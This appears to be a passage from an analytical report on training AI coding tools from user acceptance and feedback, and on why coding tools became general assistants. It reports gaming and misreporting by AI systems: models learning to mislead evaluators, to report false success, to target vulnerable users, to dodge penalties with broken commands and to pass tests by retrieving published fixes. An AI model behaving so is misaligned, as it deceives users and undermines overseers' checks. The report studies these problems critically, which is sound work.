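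What the programmer was doing at that moment seems to matter much more. In an earlier study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled their activity at each point with one of 12 states. A model without these labels predicted acceptance with 61.9 per cent accuracy, and a model with them reached 83.6 per cent. The programmers already knew which suggestions they had accepted, which may have influenced their labels. But if the result holds up, a developer who wants to predict acceptance has a good reason to collect data about the user's state of mind. Copilot's logs don't record whether the programmer is reading the suggestion, thinking about their own code or looking at documentation.

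The researchers then used their acceptance model to decide which past suggestions Copilot should have hidden. In one setting it hid 52.9 per cent of them, and programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent of those. Programmers had accepted 22.5 out of every 100 suggestions, and the model would have hidden about 4.6 of those 22.5. That leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions out of 47.1 shown, an acceptance rate of 38 per cent. (The paper gives 45.6 per cent, which the researchers expect to be an overestimate.) The acceptance rate rises by more than two thirds, although no suggestion has improved and programmers have lost a few they would have used. The change may still be worthwhile, because programmers would read far fewer bad suggestions. But the acceptance rate can't show whether it is, and Mozannar and colleagues say that would take a study with users. GitHub has since built a minimal version of the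 method into Copilot.

Predicted acceptance worked badly as a way to choose between suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues took 164 Python problems with known solutions and used a simpler acceptance model to score every opening fragment of each solution. When the prompt already contained some of the solution's code, the top-scoring fragment ended within the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, it was a single token, which is a word or part of one. A short fragment is less likely to include something the programmer doesn't want. If each of five lines has an independent 90 per cent chance of being what the programmer wants, the chance that all five are is only 59 per cent. The high scores for short fragments may also reflect the kind of suggestions Copilot had shown, since the model was trained only on those.

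### Cursor Tab and the optimiser

In these experiments, the acceptance model was a separate program. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trained the completion model itself on acceptance, as Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a post written with Jacob Jackson and Phillip Kravtsov. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day.

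In the post's simplified example, the model receives a reward of 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if she rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If she accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Suppose a model receives a reward of 0.75 when a user accepts its suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected reward is 0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. At 10 per cent, it is −0.15, so the model should show nothing. The developer can set any threshold by changing the rewards for acceptance and rejection. With +a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is b/(a + b).

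Cursor used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model according to the rule

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the state of the user's code, a for the suggestion and R for the reward. π is the probability that the model makes this suggestion, and J is the average reward. The rule makes the model more likely to offer suggestions like those users accepted and less likely to offer ones like those they rejected. It is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each adjustment Cursor has to release the new version and collect new reactions. One round took between an hour and a half and two hours.

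The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions. Cursor doesn't report whether the accepted code was better.

Jain writes that the model "presumably" forms an internal estimate of the chance that the user will accept, "but we leave that up to the optimizer". The post reports no attempt to find this estimate, so its existence is a guess, though a likely one because the reward depends on whether the user accepts. The estimate would be an unintended human model of the kind Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind, one that predicts approval.

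An earlier version of Copilot apparently did the same job with a separate filter. According to the post, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15 per cent. The Cursor team's best guess is that the score predicted whether the user would accept the suggestion. An engineer could read or delete this filter, but couldn't do the same with an estimate made inside the network that writes the code.

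### When acceptance and correctness diverge

Suppose a completion model can write code in two styles. Style A is correct 90 per cent of the time but looks unfamiliar, and users accept it 50 per cent of the time. Style B is correct 70 per cent of the time but resembles what users would have written themselves, so they accept it 80 per cent of the time. Under Cursor's simplified reward, A earns 0.25 per suggestion and B earns 0.55, so training on acceptance selects B even though A is correct more often.

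How much this harms users depends on how well they check the suggestions. If acceptance were unrelated to correctness, 100 suggestions in each style would turn out as follows.

| Outcome | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 45 | 56 |
| Wrong and accepted | 5 | 24 |
| Rejected | 50 | 20 |

Users accept far more of style B's suggestions, so they get more correct code but also nearly five times as many errors. Because style B adds 11 correct suggestions and 19 errors, it's the better choice only if the harm from a wrong suggestion is less than about 58 per cent of the benefit from a correct one. That may be true of a throwaway script, but it surely isn't true of most code that other people depend on.

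Careful users would accept fewer wrong suggestions, but they can't avoid them all while these rates hold. Users accept 80 suggestions in style B, but only 70 of all the suggestions in that style are correct, so at least 10 of the accepted ones must be wrong. In style A, all 50 accepted suggestions could be correct.

### Whether approval training misleads evaluators

Users could learn to reject code that only looks right, so that they mostly accept code that is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, makes such code harder to recognize.

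The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they approximated human approval with simple tests. In a pilot study, people had judged each program mainly by writing two or three simple tests. The researchers therefore rewarded a coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. Problems had an average of 34 tests. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63).

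Ten students with programming experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on inputs of their choice, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training raised their approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed how many programs were correct. The students misjudged 45.7 per cent of programs written after training, up from 31.3 per cent. Where both versions of the model had written wrong programs, the students approved 47.9 per cent of those written after training, compared with 29.6 per cent of those written before.

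The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the wrong programs now had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them hard to read. Evaluators relied on running tests instead, and some of the wrong programs passed them all.

The evidence on programs is fairly weak (p = 0.049) because there were so few evaluators, and the model had only 7 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger group who judged answers to questions about long passages. One of the rewards in that experiment came from people's preferences between chatbot responses, which is closer to what companies collect. After the model was trained on that reward, evaluators accepted 70.2 per cent of its wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent.

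The researchers also trained a model to pass all of a problem's tests instead of only the two easiest. More of its programs were correct, and it misled evaluators far less often. So the damage came from the reward, and a better reward avoided most of it. But the poor reward also used automated tests, so a developer can't assume that training is safe from this problem just because a program grades the output.

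### Rewards from the person in the conversation

Paid evaluators usually rate other people's conversations, so the conversation contains no information about the person rating it. Users who rate their own conversations have often revealed a good deal about themselves in them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studies how this affects training.

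Researchers trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom would rate harmful responses highly. The models learned to produce such responses. In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would rate harmful responses highly. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and gave them harmful responses, while behaving normally with everyone else. It had not been asked to sort users into types, but learned to do so because that earned the highest reward.

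Averages can easily hide this kind of behaviour. In the 2 per cent experiment, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users). Mixing safety examples into the training didn't help much. Filtering out harmful conversations helped more, but in some cases the models then learned subtler versions of the same behaviour.

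The study's users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to be easily influenced. Most of the conversations were about personal matters, not technical work. The result most relevant to technical products comes from a booking task in which the booking software failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so training taught the model to report success. A programmer who reads only a coding agent's summary of its work is in a similar position.

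### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment is that this and other changes, including ones to memory, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes went out together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

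OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive response, a decision it now calls wrong. Users' approval was part of both the training reward and the test for release, so the test was no longer an independent check on the training, and the experts' impressions were more independent.

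In its first statement about GPT-4o's sycophancy, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since said that it will block a release over problems like sycophancy even when user tests look good. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

### Coding agents that learn from live use

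By 2026, companies were applying similar methods to whole coding agents. In March, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its agent. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks on a set of evaluations that it hasn't got worse, and then releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits stayed in place 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

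Cursor trains on live users because it finds people much harder to simulate than computers, but this training also rewarded some unwanted habits. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model called a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Clarifying questions are normally a good substitute for a user model, but Cursor's model later began asking them to put off risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed that the model was making far fewer edits and changed the reward.

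Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to sustain, because people trying to get work done will complain, so each attempt to cheat serves as a bug report. This is a fair point about failures that users notice, such as Composer's missing edits, but it doesn't cover errors that people miss, such as those in the wrong programs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved.

Completion tools can also learn from the code that users end up with. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this at Tencent. When the tool makes a suggestion, the software records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the software treats whatever she has left between those two pieces of code as the right answer. A second language model trims this to a length she could have checked in seconds, and the researchers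 train the completion model to produce it. This is much more informative than a keypress, because it shows what she wanted when she rejected a suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent.

Dong and colleagues reason that professionals will correct their code because they are responsible for it. They often will, but if a programmer accepts a suggestion without noticing a bug, the buggy code can end up in the training data as a correct answer. A rise in acceptance doesn't show that the code contains fewer such bugs.

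Users produce plenty of this data. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users correct or redirect the agent in nearly half of all turns. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, says everything in its training runs can be traced to its production environment or to feedback from real users.

Users may also prefer agents that leave them less able to judge the result. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who programmed with and without coding agents. The agents helped people write more accurate code at first, and people preferred working with them. But those who had used an agent understood their code less well and did no better when they later had to extend it without help. People understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, so the researchers suggest rewarding readability during training, which a developer who trained only on preference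 would have no reason to do.

### Tests, compilers and later outcomes

Training AI to program arguably depends less on user approval than training it for most other work. A compiler rejects a program with a type error even if the user likes it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that feedback on code often identifies a specific condition that the code has violated, and that developers already use test results as training signals. The table compares the main signals available to developers.

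| Signal | What determines it | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts a suggestion | The user's judgement within seconds | Errors that aren't visible at a glance |
| User rates or complains | The user's judgement of the exchange | Errors hidden from her, and flattery |
| Code stays in place | The user's judgement after further work | Errors nobody has found yet |
| Code compiles | A program | Code that runs but does the wrong thing |
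| Code passes tests | A program, using tests that people or models wrote | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Code fails in use | Events after release | Faults that rarely occur or are hard to trace |

Developers can produce tests in very large numbers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes software that takes a bug fix from GitHub, separates it from the tests that came with it, and restores the code to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. A model in training receives a reward if its own repair passes them.

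Such tests don't depend on anyone's approval, but they have other faults. The Qwen Team found some that checked for behaviour the task never mentioned, and others that required the program to reproduce a typo. Models also found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as looking up the original fix. In one set of training runs, agents that retrieved a published solution passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. After the team filtered out poor tasks and monitored the agents, the share of benchmark tasks solved by shortcuts fell from 28.6 to 0.6 per cent, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2 to 60.5 per cent.

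An agent can cheat on a test this way without predicting anyone's reactions, and engineers can catch it by reading the log of its actions. I think this is less worrying than a model learning to satisfy reviewers, because engineers can still use the reviewers' judgement as a check.

Later outcomes are harder to use. A crash a month after release doesn't depend on whether anyone liked the code, but many people and agents may have changed the code by then. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that even within one session, a failed attempt may contain a correct diagnosis and a successful one may include several irrelevant steps. Measuring whether edits stay in place is a compromise, since Cursor can do it quickly but the result still depends on whether the user has noticed a fault.

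Companies seem to use tests for most of the training and users' reactions for what the tests leave out. Jackson and colleagues say that simulated coding environments remain the main way to train models like Composer, but don't say how much users' live reactions contribute. The Qwen Team trains on tests where it can, but argues that they cover only a small part of what people want. It calls users the most faithful verifiers, and reports that training on their feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. The team also considers users' judgements relatively robust because they reflect whether the work was useful. This view seems too optimistic given the GPT-4o update and the students who approved more of a model's wrong programs after it was trained.

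Developers can judge a model's output without relying on users' reactions, even when ordinary tests can't assess it. The Qwen Team, for example, evaluates web pages with a model that operates the finished page in a browser and scores its function, layout and appearance. The user doesn't have to approve the page, but the scoring criteria still reflect somebody's idea of what people like.

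## Why coding tools broadened into general assistants

The best-known coding tools began by finishing lines of code and, in about six years, grew into assistants that take requests, write whole programs and report back. Some developers now offer the same assistants for work that involves no programming. The tools broadened even though programming ought to be one of the easier fields in which to sell a narrow system, since compilers and tests can check so much of the work.

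### GitHub's first chatbot

Every six months or so, someone in a GitHub meeting would ask whether the company should try to build a general code generator. According to Albert Ziegler, a machine learning engineer there, the answer was always that the models weren't good enough. That changed after June 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3 and let GitHub experiment with it. Ziegler's team tested it on self-contained programming problems they had crowdsourced. It solved about half at first, and soon more than 90 per cent.

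The team first built a prototype chatbot that answered coding questions with ready-to-run code. Then they tried the version that became Copilot, which put the model in the editor, where it continued whatever the programmer was writing. Once they saw how well this worked, Ziegler recalls in GitHub's account, "the whole static question-and-answer modality was forgotten".

To use a chat window, a programmer has to stop, describe her problem and copy the answer back into her program. With code completion in the editor, the code she has already written serves as the request. Completion also suits a weaker model because the model has to produce less at a time.

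Suppose a model gets each line of code right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A one-line suggestion takes 4 seconds to read and saves 20 seconds if it is right. A twenty-line function takes two minutes to request and check, and saves ten minutes if every line is right and nothing otherwise. The table shows the average result for each at 90 and 99 per cent accuracy.

| Accuracy per line | One-line suggestion | Request for a twenty-line function |
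|---|---|---|
| 90% | Saves 14 seconds | Loses 47 seconds |
| 99% | Saves 16 seconds | Saves about 6 minutes |

The more accurate model hardly improves completion, but it makes the longer request worthwhile.

Accuracy probably wasn't the only reason GitHub dropped the chatbot, since the model eventually solved nine in ten of the test problems. But those problems were self-contained. A question from the middle of a real project depends on other code, which was already open in the editor but which the programmer would have had to paste into the chat.

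GitHub's team had one model and two ways to use it, and they preferred the one that didn't require users to make a request. This counts against the view that people always prefer to ask in plain language, although the team was choosing for customers who had not yet tried either option.

### What Codex inherited from GPT-3

OpenAI's first code model for GitHub handled only Python. OpenAI then supplied a JavaScript model and a model for many programming languages. To the team's surprise, the JavaScript model had problems that the multi-language model did not. A narrower model can therefore be worse even at its own speciality. But this comparison was between programming languages, so it doesn't show that learning from English prose makes a model better at code.

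In 2021 OpenAI released the multilingual model as Codex, which shares only its name with the company's current coding agent. GitHub describes the 2021 model as an offshoot of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on billions of lines of public code. It could still produce ordinary text.

Codex had a narrow main use but broader training, and like other language models it very probably contained some sort of model of humans before anyone used it to complete code. The history of these products can therefore show how they acquired more information about individual users and more occasions to use whatever the network already contained, but not commercial pressure adding a model of humans to a system that had none.

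Some customers noticed for themselves that Codex could do more than code. When OpenAI announced that it was closing Codex, Willison (2023) remarked in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API* that people had been using it for "all sorts of other purposes" besides code.

### The narrower products OpenAI tried before ChatGPT

In 2022 OpenAI's main product was an API, a service through which other companies' software could send text to its models. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the move to a consumer product in Rachitsky's August 2025 interview *Inside ChatGPT*. He said that OpenAI couldn't experiment quickly with the API because changing a model broke customers' apps, and that users' feedback reached the company only through the developers of those apps.

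OpenAI held a hackathon to find a product it could offer directly to the public. Most ideas were versions of a general assistant, but the volunteers also built a bot that joined meetings and a coding tool. Whenever they tested one of these specialised products, Turley said, "people wanted to use it for all this other stuff". After a couple of months, they decided to release something open-ended and see what people would do with it.

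This is the clearest report of customers pushing a narrow tool towards general use, but it comes from an executive looking back on a great success. He doesn't say how many people tested the tools or who they were. Two other accounts give different reasons for the same choice.

According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's team debated whether to launch a tool for meetings, writing or coding because they had seen the model's limitations. John Schulman, a co-founder, argued for keeping the product broad. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted by Willison (2025), the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on products for particular domains, but returned to it in November after those products had "failed to catch on internally".

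According to all the accounts, OpenAI seriously considered narrower products and gave them up. The accounts do not establish whether outside testers, OpenAI's own staff or one persuasive co-founder influenced that decision most. None of them describes a narrow coding tool that OpenAI released and customers then rejected.

Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had little evidence of demand. About 50 friends and relatives of the team had tried the chatbot, and around a tenth of them used it every day. Two of those daily users were company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Most staff guessed that the public version would attract between 10,000 and 50,000 users. It passed a million within five days.

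Schulman came to conversational systems through WebGPT, a system he worked on in 2021 that answered questions by searching the web. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that the next version clearly had to be conversational, because people usually want to ask follow-up questions and the system should sometimes ask what they meant. The team built it on GPT-3.5, which finished training in early 2022, and soon found that it was good at helping with code. Earlier chatbots, such as Google's Meena and LaMDA, had mostly been used for entertainment.

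Conversation also made training easier for the developer, regardless of what customers wanted. OpenAI had trained its earlier models to complete text in a helpful way, a task Schulman considered too vague for both the model and the people labelling its data. The labellers already had an intuition of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so they could judge the model's replies more easily.

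ChatGPT's success owed little to a new underlying model. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, pointed out that much the same models had been available through the API for almost a year. Schulman said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw ability. He thought ChatGPT was easier to use, in part because "it more readily infers intent" and because users could get what they wanted by going back and forth.

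That is an insider's explanation of why a product that was better at inferring what people mean beat one that was worse at it, not a controlled comparison. ChatGPT also had a free public website, while OpenAI had never pitched the earlier versions to the public. Leike said at the time that the team didn't understand why it had spread so fast.

### Two days in March 2023

OpenAI gave GitHub Next, GitHub's research department, early access to GPT-4. Idan Gazit, its senior director, recalls "a race to discover what the new models are capable of doing". Over several months his researchers tried out ideas and kept the promising ones. One group had to find a way to put AI into GitHub's website. They chose pull requests and experimented with automatic review suggestions, test generation and summaries. As the deadline approached, some of the prototypes weren't working well enough, so the group concentrated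 on summaries.

GitHub was working to a deadline set by OpenAI. Mario Rodriguez, a vice president at GitHub, says the company wanted its own announcement to accompany the launch of GPT-4. The research projects weren't ready for customers, so managers instead wrote down an ambition to make Copilot available in every tool and for every task, "conversational by default", and personalised to the knowledge of the individual, project, team and community. GitHub released a preview of Copilot Chat on 22 March 2023.

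GitHub had returned to the idea it abandoned in 2020, with a stronger model and an explicit plan to model individual users. On the five-step scale from the report's first section, adapting to what each user knows would take Copilot from pooled statistics (step 2) to a lasting profile (step 4) or an estimate of the user's knowledge (step 5). This was an ambition, and the account doesn't describe a user model in the preview itself.

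In this account, customers influenced Copilot for Docs mainly after the decision to build it. Eddie Aftandilian, who led the work, reasoned that nobody likes reading documentation and that programmers lose a lot of time to it. He made this judgement about what people needed while looking for uses for a search engine his team had already built. He later learned from testers that the chat format made answers feel less authoritative, so people were more tolerant of mistakes. A developer with an unreliable model therefore has a reason to prefer chat even if customers haven't requested it.

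OpenAI gave customers three days' notice that it would close public access to Codex on 23 March, the day after GitHub's preview. A customer posted the company's email in the forum thread *Who is still using Codex?* (2023). OpenAI wrote that it was closing access because its GPT-3.5 models had improved at coding. It recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo, which could write code and also had "flexible natural language capabilities".

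Codex had been a free trial since 2021, so when OpenAI closed it and recommended GPT-3.5 instead, the company was also ending a service that earned nothing. The closure therefore doesn't simply show the market choosing a general model over a specialised one. Some customers wanted to keep Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*, OpenAI responded that it hadn't realised how much people liked the model and would keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply for access, and AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* criticised the company for offering it only "for a limited period of time".

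OpenAI also seems to have used Codex to build later general models. Linares Pellicer, in *GPT is something really wide*, reports that OpenAI made text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, by fine-tuning a Codex model on text. This is a brief secondary account. If it is right, the line of models that led to ChatGPT includes a code model that was itself made from a general language model.

Later that year, OpenAI made conversation the standard format for its API customers too. In the older Completions API, a program sends text and the model continues it. OpenAI labelled this API "legacy" and said that it had no plans to release new models there and that future improvements would go to the chat version. A company that wanted the newest OpenAI model, even for a purely technical job, would have to send its problem as a chat message.

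### When one general model is cheaper

A simple comparison of costs explains why a developer might prefer one model for everything. Suppose a company wants to serve several uses, such as coding, writing and meeting notes. A separate model for use i costs F_i to build and maintain. One general model costs F, but it is worth less to people with use i than a specialised model would be, by an amount L_i. The general model is the better choice when

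F + ΣL_i < ΣF_i

where Σ means the total over all the uses.

Suppose the general model costs $60 million, each separate model costs $10 million, and the general model loses $2 million of value in each use. With five uses, the general model costs $70 million (60 + 10), while five separate models cost $50 million. With ten uses, the general model costs $80 million (60 + 20), while ten separate models cost $100 million. The general model becomes cheaper at the eighth use.

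Companies can also build the general model and then train a specialised version of it for each use. Codex was one such version. If each version costs $1 million and recovers all the lost value, the totals are as follows.

| Approach | Five uses | Ten uses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | $50 million | $100 million |
| One general model | $70 million | $80 million |
| General model with a specialised version for each use | $65 million | $70 million |

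With ten uses, the specialised versions are the cheapest choice. But they don't help anyone who wants a system without human models, because each starts from a network that has learned from human writing. STEM AI, Hubinger's proposal for a system trained only on technical problems, belongs in the first row and has to compete with specialised versions that cost a tenth as much once the general model exists.

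The specialised versions are worth keeping only while the general model is noticeably worse. If the general model improves at coding until L_i is $0.5 million, a version that costs $1 million is no longer worth keeping. OpenAI's stated reason for closing Codex fits this, although it published no figures for the value lost or the cost saved.

A large market, by contrast, favors a separate model for code, because the value lost to worse code grows with the number of users while the cost of building a model changes little. If slightly worse code costs each programmer $1 a year, the loss is $1 million with a million programmers and $20 million with 20 million, which is twice the cost of a separate model in the example. This may be partly why Cursor trains its own models for code. Cursor Tab would also benefit from a small model that is cheap to run, because it answers so many requests. The formula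 leaves out this running cost.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that a search engine and a playful chatbot require very different behaviour from a language model, and that making one technology work well across all its uses was a key challenge. This difficulty would raise L_i. The trouble with GitHub's JavaScript model suggests that L_i can also be negative, if a broader model does better at the narrow task.

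The formula leaves out the loss of safety that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. A programmer who only wants code gets a system that has learned about people, partly because other customers want help with their emails. If this makes her review of the code less reliable, the loss belongs in L_i, but the company will count it only if she notices and is willing to pay for something better. She is unlikely to notice, because the bad work looks good to her.

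### Cursor's users move to agents

Cursor provides the best evidence of what programmers choose, because its editor offers both code completion and a conversational agent. In March 2025, about 2.5 times as many people used Tab, its completion tool, as used its agent. By February 2026, the agent had twice as many users as Tab (Truell, 2026, *The third era of AI software development*).

Truell attributes the change to better models, which could take in more information, use more tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. Programmers' habits shifted slowly during the summer of 2025 and then rapidly over the following winter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor released new coding models. This matches the earlier illustration, in which a gain in accuracy helps long requests much more than it helps completion.

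Truell works for Cursor, which has an interest in describing agents as the future, and he doesn't explain how the company counts users. The ratio also doesn't show that people gave up completion. Agent usage grew more than fifteenfold in a year. If the number of agent users grew that much, the number of Tab users must have roughly tripled. If the growth came mainly from each person using the agent more, the number of Tab users may have fallen. Truell says that most Cursor users now never press the Tab key. The ratio is consistent with that, because it puts Tab users at between a third and a half of everyone who uses either tool.

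Other companies have extended their coding agents beyond programming. Anthropic built on Claude Code to make Cowork, a product for general office work, and OpenAI has broadened its current Codex agent in the same way. The technical step is small, because an agent that can read, edit and check a folder of code can do the same with invoices. But invoices don't usually come with automated tests to check the work against. The further these agents move from programming, the more they have to rely on the user to judge whether the work is right, and the more useful it becomes to predict her judgment.

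### Demand pull and technology push

Economists distinguish between *demand pull*, in which companies find a way to supply something customers want, and *technology push*, in which a new technique makes something possible or cheap and companies look for people to sell it to. A developer of narrow systems could resist technology push more easily than demand pull. If companies add conversation mainly because they can, a competitor that leaves it out may lose few customers.

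New models drove much of GitHub's move toward chat. The company had GPT-4 before it had decided how to use it, and it timed its announcement to the model's launch. A new model also prompted its first attempt at a chatbot, but when GitHub had to choose between conversation and code completion in 2020, it chose completion.

Commercial push can't easily explain ChatGPT's popularity, though. Developers had been able to use much the same models for almost a year, and a chatbot OpenAI demonstrated at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 had drawn almost no interest. ChatGPT added training on conversations and a website that anybody could use, and far more people came than OpenAI's staff had expected. This is strong evidence that people wanted a free, open-ended assistant, weaker evidence that they would pay for one, and no evidence of how many programmers wanted their coding tools to do other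 things.

Cursor's figures suggest that both demand and technology drove the change. Its users could choose completion or the agent, and they moved to the agent as the models behind it improved. They presumably would have liked to delegate whole tasks in 2021 too, but the models then did it too badly. On this reading, demand sets the direction of the change, and its timing depends on the technology. Narrow products could face real pressure even if customers hadn't asked for conversational tools in advance, because customers could switch once the alternative worked.

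Developers also had their own reasons to build general assistants, whether or not customers preferred them. OpenAI wanted direct contact with users so that it could learn from them faster, and Turley says the team released an open-ended product to see the real range of uses. A general assistant attracts a wider range of requests than a narrow tool, along with many reactions to train on. Some of the team also worried that other companies would release chatbots first, according to a New York Times report cited by The Verge.

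If this account is right, the pressure on narrow coding tools should grow as general models improve, even if customers' wishes stay the same, because customers will give up less by using a general product for technical work. Narrow tools would then be safest for jobs that general models still do much worse, or that people do so often that a small advantage in quality or price justifies buying a separate tool.

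### Less conversation and more guessing

Developers may converse less with coding agents as the agents improve. Truell describes the coding agents of 2025 as working in a loop of prompts and responses, with the developer involved at every step. Cursor's cloud agents, launched in February 2026, run on their own virtual machines, so a developer can hand over a task and return hours later to a finished result. These agents created 35 per cent of the pull requests that Cursor merged into its own code at the time. Truell expects agents of this kind to do the vast majority of development work within a year. He describes the developer's job as shifting from guiding the code to "defining the problem and setting review criteria".

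An agent that works alone for hours needs a user model at least as much as one that doesn't. In the earlier example of the engineer with a slow solver, a wrong guess about what she wanted meant a loss of 10 units and a question meant a loss of 2, so the agent should guess whenever its chance of being wrong was below 20 per cent. If the agent works alone for three hours and she discovers a wrong guess only at the end, the loss from that guess might rise to 40. The threshold then falls to 2/40, or 5 per cent, so an agent that is 90 per cent sure should ask instead of guessing.

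The agent can still ask questions, but only at the start will they cause little disruption. If the user has moved on to other work, a question halfway through may interrupt her or wait an hour for an answer. If that raises the burden of asking to 8 while a mistake still counts as 40, the threshold returns to 8/40, or 20 per cent, and the agent should carry on with its guess. The first few minutes therefore matter more than they did, and a product that can already predict what its user wants has a larger advantage.

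OpenAI has said openly that it wants such a product. Turley told Rachitsky that he imagines an entity that already understands a person's overall goals and has context on her life, so she doesn't have to describe each problem in detail. He also wants it to get to know her over time, and he called ChatGPT's 2025 memory improvements just the beginning. His plan combines this deeper user model with the ability to act for longer.

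Truell's review criteria are another way to avoid wrong guesses. If the engineer states at the start that the solver must give the same answers as before, to twelve decimal places, and run in half the time, she has written most of a specification. The agent can test its work against that specification for hours without information about her. Long independent runs therefore make a clear specification more valuable for the same reason that they make a user model more valuable. Customers who dislike writing specifications will prefer the user model, but companies that run many agents at once may find that exact criteria save them more trouble.

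Parallel agents also allow a cruder solution. Truell reports that developers at Cursor now start several agents at once. The engineer could ask one agent to make the solver faster with identical answers and another to make it faster with rougher ones, then keep whichever result she needs. This doubles the computing required, but neither agent has to guess which version she meant.

A developer's final review may become less informative, however. Earlier agents returned a list of changes to the code, while cloud agents return logs, video recordings and live previews. The reason Truell gives for the change is that developers who run many agents don't have time to reconstruct what each one did. A recording can show that a feature works in the case the agent selected, but an error in another case may be visible only in the code.

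## How scientific and mathematical tools gained conversation

OpenAI made its first code model from a language model, so coding products could become conversational without a new kind of underlying model. Many scientific tools had a different starting point. AlphaFold accepts protein sequences and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, accepts formal mathematics, but neither can answer a question in English.

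Developers can make such a tool conversational in two ways. In *absorption*, a language model learns the technical task, so that one network can, for example, both predict whether a drug is toxic and discuss the prediction. In *attachment*, a language model calls the unchanged specialised tool and relays the result to the user. Calpha, the protein chat model, combines the two, because its developers trained the language model on proteins but used an existing structure generator for folding.

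Absorption puts technical skill in the same weights as whatever the network has learned about people. Attachment keeps the two in separate programs, although information about the user can still pass between them.

### Galactica's three days

Meta's Galactica was an early attempt to build scientific knowledge into a language model. Its developers trained it on a curated collection of scientific papers, reference works and other sources, using special markers to set off the strings of letters that represent molecules and proteins. According to *Galactica* (2022), researchers could then ask about a molecule in ordinary language. The paper's abstract, reprinted in *LitLLMs, LLMs for Literature Review* (2024), called language models "a new interface for science". Galactica performed well for its time. Its largest version solved 20.4 per cent of a standard set of competition mathematics problems,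 compared with 8.8 per cent for Google's much larger PaLM.

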